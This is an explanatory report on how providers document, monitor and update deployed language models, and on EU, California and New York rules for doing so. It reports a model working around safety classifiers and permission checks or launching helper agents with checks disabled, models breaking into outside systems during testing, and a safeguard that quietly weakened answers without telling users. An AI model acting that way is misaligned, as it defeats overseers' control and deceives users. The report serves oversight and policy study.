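# Governing language models after release: documentation, harm monitoring and updates

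## Documents, monitoring and updates in the life of a deployed model

A large language model is a program that generates text from patterns it has learned in a large body of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and offer them to the public in chat applications, and to other businesses through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Companies continue to work on a model after release. They publish documents on what it can do and where it fails, monitor how it behaves with real users, and modify or withdraw it when harm appears or when the law or company policy changes.

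A model's *provider* is the company that develops it and offers it to others. A *deployer* is an organisation, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant, that builds a product or service on that model. A company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own GPT models.

### The model and the deployed system

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers used to compute an answer to a request. The weights stay fixed until the provider trains the model again. Users interact with a *deployed system*, which combines the weights with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), filters (separate programs, also called classifiers, that block or redirect some requests and answers), tools such as web search, and settings. A change to any of these can change the answers.

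Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 directly measures this effect. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas and measured how often its answers did not help with the harm. The rate was 94.67% through the API without a system prompt, and 99.53% with a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, the company's chat site. Failures fell from about 53 per thousand requests to about 5. With the prompt, the model also refused 0.34% of a set of sensitive but legitimate requests, compared with none through the API. Anthropic left its production filters out of both tests, which suggests that the prompt was the cause. It graded strictly, counting as failures many answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

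Anthropic's Fable and Mythos run on identical weights but have different filters. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with classifiers that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos for vetted people and organisations. It kept this arrangement for its next release, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). One name can also cover several models. OpenAI's GPT-5 consisted of a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback variants and a router that chose among them, as tairc explains in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*. Test results therefore mean little without a record of the configuration that produced them.

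### The main documents

The model card is the oldest of the documents that providers now publish. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to faults discovered only after companies had deployed their models. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later showed with other researchers that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

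A *model card* states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. In the original design, by Mitchell and colleagues, it is one to two pages long, has nine sections, and breaks results down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and race. The version entry records how the model differs from its predecessors, so that readers can match a known bug to the right release. Mitchell and colleagues intended the cards for engineers, firms choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model who may want a remedy. Their two sample cards described single-purpose programs, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. General-purpose models need far more testing, and *EvalCards* (2025) criticises the template for lacking a dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

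Large providers now publish a longer release document, the *system card*, which covers the deployed system, its risk tests and its safeguards. Customers, researchers and regulators read it. The card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The term has no agreed meaning, as tairc observes. One company may use it for a description of an application's architecture, and another for an account of the tests and release decision behind a family of models.

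A provider can revise a system card after publishing it. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and changed it two days later. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models lists corrections to labels and spelling, as well as edits that followed a change in the product. The original card disclosed that, in a narrow set of cases, the system would give weaker help with developing frontier AI models without telling the user. After heavy criticism, the company replaced this with a visible switch to an older model. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, puts the reversal within 48 hours. Anthropic then rewrote the description in the card and removed a footnote that no longer applied. Critics could object only because the company had documented a safeguard that users would not have seen.

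Providers write three further documents that apply across many models:

- A *usage policy* contains the rules on what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's lists prohibited uses and adds requirements for high-risk ones; businesses that serve minors, for instance, must adopt extra safeguards. The provider can revise it without touching the model.
- A *behaviour specification* is the provider's account of how its model should behave. It guides the staff who train and test the model, and it gives the public something to hold the results against. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. OpenAI has a Model Spec, and OpenAI directs ChatGPT users to the latest version in its release notes. A revision changes few answers until the provider retrains the model or rewrites its system prompt.
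- A *safety framework* sets thresholds for severe risks and the safeguards that each one triggers. It binds the company's own release decisions and tells regulators and the public how the company makes them. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare expertise that a new weapon would require. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

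These documents depend on one another. If a provider replaces the model behind a product without changing the product itself, old test results may no longer apply. If it keeps the model but adds web browsing, the risks change even though the model card is still accurate.

### The cycle after release

In outline, the provider documents the model, releases it, monitors it, decides whether a problem calls for action, updates the deployed system, and documents it again.

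Monitoring draws on *production traffic*, the conversations and requests that a deployed system handles. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes automatic monitoring of GPT-6 Astra when it works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. This monitoring can trigger a safety alert or stop a conversation for review. Providers can also estimate *prevalence*, the share of conversations or responses in which a given behaviour occurs. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching helper agents with such checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (fewer than 100 per million).

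Providers also learn of possible harms through complaints from users, deployers and outside researchers. These complaints matter because providers rarely begin with a full list of what to look for. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

*Post-market monitoring* is a provider's legal duty to watch its product after release. A *serious incident* is an event severe enough that a law requires someone to report it, though the definition varies by law. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

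Companies can easily neglect to update a model's documentation when they change the model. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) write in *AI Transparency Atlas* that major capability updates and safety interventions rarely lead to corresponding changes in the documents. They offer this as a general observation, without counting how often it happens.

### Ways to change a deployed system

A provider that decides to act has several options. The speeds below are rough orders of magnitude.

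| Change | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Everyone who moves to the new version | Unrelated behaviour can shift |
| System prompt edit | Minutes to hours | Only products that use that prompt | More refusals, or a different tone elsewhere |
| New or altered filter | Hours to days | Everyone whose requests pass through it | Some legitimate requests fail |
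| Usage policy change | Days to weeks | All customers, on paper | None on the answers; the effect depends on enforcement |
| Access limit | Hours to days | People outside the permitted group | Legitimate users lose out too |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Hours, if the old version still runs | Everyone on the current version | Old faults return and improvements disappear |
| Withdrawal | Days to months | Every user and every product built on the model | Deployers must migrate and test again |

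Retraining changes a model more deeply than other updates do, but it is the hardest to target. Fable 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but it scored lower than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on harmful requests without a system prompt (94.67% compared with 97.09%). Although these are successive models rather than one model retrained to fix a single fault, a targeted repair carries a similar risk of improving one behavior while worsening another.

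A system prompt is much easier to edit than a trained model. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that updates to the prompt in the company's own apps do not apply to the API, so a fix made there does not reach deployers who use the API. An edit may also affect answers it was not meant to change. The software developer Simon Willison found that the prompt for Fable 5.1 had a new instruction to keep answers brief, along with an example that led the model to offer a drawing of a skateboarding axolotl. He wondered whether axolotls would now appear slightly more often in other answers.

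False alarms are the usual drawback of filters, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers will block some benign or borderline requests. They block less defensive coding work than Fable 5's classifiers did, but more than those of Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in cybersecurity.

Developers can limit access to a model for reasons unrelated to harm. To preserve capacity, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models in September 2026 to customers who had actively used them before.

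Developers usually give notice before withdrawing a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, though previews may get as little as two weeks, and it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Its schedule does not look entirely consistent with that policy. GPT-5 has six months between notice and shutdown, but GPT-4.1 has only three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and OpenAI gives no reason. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data) shut down along with the base model.

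### Snapshots and aliases

Whether an update reaches a deployer depends partly on the name the deployer uses to request the model. A *snapshot* is a fixed, dated version, and an *alias* is a general name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. Deployers that use an alias get improvements without any work, but their product's answers may change unexpectedly.

Model names can make it hard to tell a snapshot from an alias. For one older Claude model, "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" is a fixed snapshot and "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias. Anthropic then dropped the dates, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks like an alias but is a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes this confusion as common.

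OpenAI changed the model behind its "chat-latest" alias on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, at intervals of six to nine weeks. It announced each switch in its changelog but did not describe how the answers would differ. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" alias.

Even a snapshot does not freeze the whole deployed system. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model name will stay the same, but warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word) can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded the models' understanding of images, without changing the model names. It announced the fix and advised customers who rely on image inputs to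 rerun their tests. A change that a provider makes to a deployed system without announcing it is a *silent update*, which customers can discover only from the system's behaviour.

### An invented case

Suppose a provider releases a model whose system card reports good results on medical test questions, all of them complete and clearly worded. The provider runs its own chat app on an alias, and a pharmacy chain builds an assistant on the snapshot, using its own system prompt.

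Some weeks later a pharmacist reports that the chat app told a patient who had missed a dose of blood thinner to take two the next day. The pharmacist caught the mistake, so this is a near miss. The provider samples 200,000 conversations and finds 1,000 about missed doses, of which 40 contain the same bad advice. That is 0.02% of all the sampled conversations but 4% of those about missed doses, and the 4% is the better measure of the danger to patients. Then a second patient follows the advice and goes to hospital. The provider's lawyers must work out whether this is a serious incident under the laws that apply.

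On the first day the provider adds a line to its app's system prompt. The pharmacy's assistant keeps giving the bad advice because it runs on a different prompt. On the third day the provider puts a filter in front of both products. The filter also blocks correct answers about certain contraceptive pills, for which the standard instruction can be to take two in one day. Two months later a retrained snapshot handles most of these questions properly, and the provider points the alias to it and loosens the filter. The pharmacy stays on the old snapshot until it has tested the new one. The new system card includes a test on missed doses, and the provider adds a warning to the old card because people still use the old model. The provider then samples conversations again to see whether the 4% has fallen.

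An outsider checking this story would need several kinds of evidence. Legal and policy texts would show what the provider had to report and had promised to do. An audit of its documents would show whether it ever added the warning to the old card. Comparing pre-release test results with behaviour in use could indicate whether the provider might have foreseen the fault, but the prevalence figure can come only from an analysis of users' conversations. Researchers without access to those conversations could still ask the system the same questions every month and see when the answers changed. Incident records would document the hospital case, but not the number of conversations behind it. A case study could reconstruct why the provider chose a prompt edit first. Surveys and user reports would show what the pharmacists and patients noticed and whether anyone told them about the fix.

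## What laws and company policies require after release

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties for providers of released models. California has a narrower law in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws rely heavily on safety frameworks that large providers write for themselves, and regulators can check whether a provider follows its own framework.

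### Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act

The act regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

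Article 53 applies to every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give separate documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The act calls companies that build on a model *downstream providers*, which would include the pharmacy chain in the invented case. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must keep both sets of documentation up to date throughout the model's life. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the models carry systemic risk.

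*Systemic risk* means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model itself. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The experts who led the drafting of the detailed rules assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. In a statement attached to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could cross the compute threshold within a few years.

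Both articles are brief, and a voluntary *Code of Practice* from July 2025 turns them into specific measures. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code by May 2026 and Meta had not. A company that does not sign must show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) warns that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission's guidelines are not binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

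### The Model Documentation Form

A signatory can meet most of the documentation duty by filling in the European Commission's standard *Model Documentation Form*. The form has tick boxes for three audiences: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities, and downstream providers. The table lists some of its entries.

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
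|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, public versions, release date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usage policy; intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type and source of training data; how the provider cleaned it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Size band only | Size band only |
| Computation used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
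| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checks for bias or unsuitable material in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software and hardware needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

Downstream providers should receive the items meant for them without asking. The AI Office has to request its items, give a legal basis and a purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. The form has no column for the public, and the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* only encourages companies to consider publishing some of the material. Anyone who receives the documentation must protect trade secrets. Outside researchers have no right to see the form to check whether a provider revised it after changing a model.

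The form is also short, with recommended lengths of 20 words for the model's architecture, 200 for its intended uses and 400 for the training process. It has no entry for test results or known failures, which were central to the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. A downstream provider can ask a signatory for further information that it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the signatory normally has 14 days to answer. The pharmacy chain could use this to ask about missed doses, but only if it thought to raise the issue itself.

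Signatories must revise the documentation when relevant information changes, including when they release an updated version of the same model. They must keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market, regardless of when those versions were replaced. The form has fields for a date and a version number, but the chapter sets no deadline for revisions and does not require a list of changes. Signatories decide for themselves which changes are relevant.

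### Monitoring and reporting on the most capable models

The Code's safety chapter is stricter, but it applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring, a signatory must gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what its tools and access allow, and what effects it has. This information should help the signatory judge whether the risks are still acceptable. If the signatory runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model there too.

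The measure is much less strict about methods. It lists eleven examples, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding faults, searches of public forums and known malware, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and records of usage policy breaches. Signatories must "take into account" this list, but they do not have to use any particular method. The measure sets no sampling rate and does not require providers to estimate prevalence. A provider that reads complaints and one that samples 200,000 conversations could both argue that they comply.

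Measure 3.5 is also narrow in subject. The examples of systemic risk in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Bad advice about a missed dose of blood thinner would probably fall outside the measure, however often the model gave it.

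The rules on outside testers are firmer. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may skip this only if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed. Under the required disclosure procedure, signatories can normally delay publication of a finding for at most 30 business days, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

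A signatory records what it learns in a *Model Report*, a document for the AI Office. In the report, the signatory describes the model's versions, explains how it intends the model to behave, includes the system prompt, and argues that the risks are acceptable. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail, which is useful after release because both the signatory and the regulator can watch for those conditions.

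Under Measure 7.6, a company must update the report when it reasonably believes that developments have "materially undermined" its argument that the risk is acceptable. Such developments can include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, serious incidents and near misses. Giving a model web access might well require an update, while a one-line edit to its system prompt usually would not. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. The company decides first whether an update is needed, and the AI Office may learn of that decision only later.

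A signatory must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed, the signatory will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog of what changed and why. The signatory must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days.

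Under Measure 1.3, a company similarly reviews its safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if an incident or a new capability casts doubt on it. The review must record any time the company did not follow the framework, and why. One way to satisfy Commitment 8, which covers staffing, is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for dividing up these roles, the area the Commission considers most in need of clarification.

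### When a changed model counts as a new one

The legal treatment of a change depends on who makes it. According to Orrick's summary of the guidelines, *EU Commission* (2025), a model remains the same model in law if its original provider develops it further after the main training run. This applies both before and after release, and it includes fine-tuning for a special purpose. The provider therefore has to update its existing documentation, and it may also keep an older model's deadline. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so on this reading a version of such a model fine-tuned in 2026 would have the same deadline.

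A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because such a change is hard to measure, the guidelines presume one when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* describes a fallback for companies that do not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. They use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models. The new provider has to document only its modification and the new training data.

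Very few deployers will come near these figures. Changing a system prompt or adding a filter takes no training computation, and ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of what the original run used. The threshold therefore spares small firms a great deal of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. A brief fine-tuning run on a few examples can weaken a model's refusals, and the deployer would have no duty under Article 53 to document it.

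The act has another test, which does not depend on computation, for *high-risk AI systems*, such as those employers use in hiring. A *substantial modification* is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance assessment, and that affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. A company that makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties for that system.

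Most of the act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules. The postponed rules include requirements for technical documentation and automatic logs, and deployers' duties to monitor systems in use. Certain deployers will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a system, and revise the assessment if relevant facts change. In practice, the separate post-market monitoring duty for high-risk systems, in Article 72, will start on the same dates. Some prohibitions already apply, including a ban since 2 December 2026 on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images.

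### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. During that year the office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) describes these talks as the office's first choice, even now that the office has formal enforcement powers.

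Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information from a company. If these are not enough, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the company to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market. The company can offer commitments during this process, and the Commission can make them legally binding.

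Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August 2026 alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that ignore a request or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 of the act, as adopted in 2024, applies the 3% maximum to those failures too.

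The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission asked how companies protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use once a model is public. Not every provider received a request, since the Commission had already been in close contact with some.

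Measure 3.5 does not specify a monitoring method, so the office could compare providers' practices only through their answers to the monitoring question. Confidentiality rules protect those answers.

The most prominent cases so far arose during testing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic models reached the internet and broke into outside organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. In November, the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are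 becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 6 December 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies. The act exempts research activities, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents that occurred before release. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents the cases as a test of that boundary, so their outcome may reveal little about how the office would treat a company that monitored a released model badly.

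Staffing could also limit the office. Christoph describes the unit that supervises models with systemic risk as small, and cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, an advocacy group, for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law relies mainly on published frameworks and transparency reports, along with incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

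A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law does not define "substantially modified", so a company has to decide whether a retrained snapshot needs a new report.

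Large developers must also publish their safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about catastrophic risk.

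SB 53 and the EU Code call for similar documents, but for different readers. Under the Code, the AI Office can see an unredacted Model Report with test results and sample outputs, while the public may see only a summary or nothing. SB 53's documents are less detailed, but anyone can read them, compare them with earlier versions and complain. Neither covers everyday faults very well. SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

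New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought the two closer. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report on new and substantially modified models. The act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not take effect until January 2027, so it has not yet been enforced.

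### How companies revise their own policies

Companies had both tightened and loosened the rules in their safety frameworks before any law required them to explain such changes.

Anthropic keeps past versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online with notes on what changed. Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 standard, the company's safeguards for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under the new version, Anthropic no longer had to protect a model's weights against sophisticated insiders to meet the standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to hold back more capable models unless it had the required safeguards in place. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do,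 and added regular public risk reports.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. A new clause allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included publicly acknowledging the change. The revision also removed persuasion as a category of severe risk and left it to OpenAI's usage policy and behaviour specification. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025. OpenAI still has to assess that risk for the European market because it signed the EU Code, which includes harmful manipulation among its systemic risks.

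Usage policies can change with less notice. On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a broader rule against using its services to cause harm or develop weapons. In its changelog, OpenAI described the revision as making the policy clearer and adding guidance for particular services. Journalists at The Intercept spotted the deletion by comparing versions. Anthropic announced its revision of 15 September 2025 a month in advance. The revision added rules against using AI agents to break into computer systems, narrowed a broad restriction on political content to deceptive or disruptive uses, and limited the extra requirements for high-risk uses to products that serve consumers. A law firm using Claude only for its own staff, for instance, no longer had to meet those requirements.

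The new laws make such revisions easier to see, at least for frameworks. Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the change and justify it. The EU Code also requires frameworks to remain at least "state-of-the-art", which gives the AI Office grounds to object to a weaker one. The laws cover usage policies less thoroughly. The EU form includes a link to the policy, and California's transparency report mentions restrictions on use, but neither law requires a company to explain why it deleted a clause.

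### "Trust but verify" and the problem of self-declaration

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed that the state regulate advanced AI on the principle of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, develops the case. It starts from an evidence dilemma, in which governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. On this view, the law's main product is evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

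The paper does not present SB 53 as sufficient. It calls for California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors now have a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law.

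Critics object that verification is largely missing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing against adopting the law nationwide, so it had reason to stress its gaps. But critics make a similar complaint in Europe, where the AI Office has much stronger powers. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk describes, argues that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check claims about training computation and test results independently.

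Supporters can answer that a published declaration is already useful. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out that much of SB 53 codifies what big companies claimed to do anyway. But a company that breaks a promise in its framework now risks a penalty, and employees who know that a declaration is false have legal protection if they report it. Inspectors can also use declarations to decide what to check. In Europe, the AI Office can compare a Model Report with the random samples of model outputs that the report must contain, ask for more samples, and then test the model.

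This reply is stronger in Europe than in California, because SB 53 gives the state no comparable power to demand access to a model. Even in Europe, its strength depends on whether the AI Office has the staff to test models and chooses to do so. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which views SB 53 more favorably than the law's critics do, proposes judging the law by the value of the information it produces. That seems a fair standard for the EU Code as well. A Model Report submitted on time would do little beyond meeting the deadline if it contained nothing the AI Office could check.

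### Duties on paper and in practice

Company practice can differ from what the act requires, as one Article 53 duty shows. From August 2025, the act required providers of new models to publish a summary of their training data. A year later, Euractiv found that many companies had given only sketchy information or none at all. The Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about their compliance with copyright rules, including developers that had not published the summary.

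The Commission had also announced that, in the rules' first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and would not count the gaps as breaches. That policy ended on 2 August 2026, but the Code's wording did not change that day.

A company's own framework also shows only what it promised to do on a given date, though an archived copy can prove that it later changed a clause. Neither document shows whether staff followed the clause while it was in force, or whether following it prevented any harm. For example, a provider must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its risk assessment no longer holds. If its monitoring is too weak to find those grounds, the report can stay unchanged for months while the model's behaviour gets worse.

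## Audits of what companies publish about their models

The reports and forms that companies prepare for the EU's AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can read only what companies publish. Several research groups now audit these public documents. In a documentation audit, they score a company on whether its documents contain specific information, such as a model's size or the procedure for reporting misuse. They do not test the model or inspect the company.

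The best-known audit is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. (A *foundation model* is roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose AI model.) Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition, which came out on 9 December 2025. There appears to be no 2026 edition yet.

### How the auditors work

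*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and computation; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern what happens afterwards, including usage, monitoring and usage policies. Because every indicator counts equally, a company's total depends heavily on what it discloses about training. Anthropic earned 3 of the 34 points for resources and 43 of the other 66.

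For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers asked 23 companies in April 2025 for reports covering all of the index's indicators. Seven agreed, or 30%, compared with 74% the year before. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers considered six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, too important to leave out, so they wrote those reports themselves using company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings.

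Two members of the team then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to make an initial response. On average, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final mean score. Because replying raised scores this much, the process favours companies with staff to spare for it.

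Finding what a company has published is harder than scoring it. For the six companies that sent no report, the team also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent missed information that people had found on 8 indicators per company, but it found information that people had missed on 13. It also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove. An entry of "no information found" can therefore mean that the auditors overlooked something the company had published.

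Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could include information they had never published. Companies that refuse to take part may also be more secretive in general.

Some of the researchers have ties to the industry or its regulation. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, though the team says it had finalized the scores before then. Rishi Bommasani helped write the EU Code of Practice.

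### Scoring one indicator

Indicator 81 covers misuse, where someone uses a model to cause real harm, for instance in a cyberattack. To earn the point, a company must state how to report misuse, how quickly it will respond, and whether and when it will disclose the results. It does not have to publish every case.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores Claude 4. Anthropic pointed to its threat intelligence reports, which describe real attempts to misuse Claude and the company's responses, but the auditors gave it 0 because they found no policy on when it makes misuse reports public. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) similarly lists two of Anthropic's published misuse reports but records no framework for reporting serious incidents.

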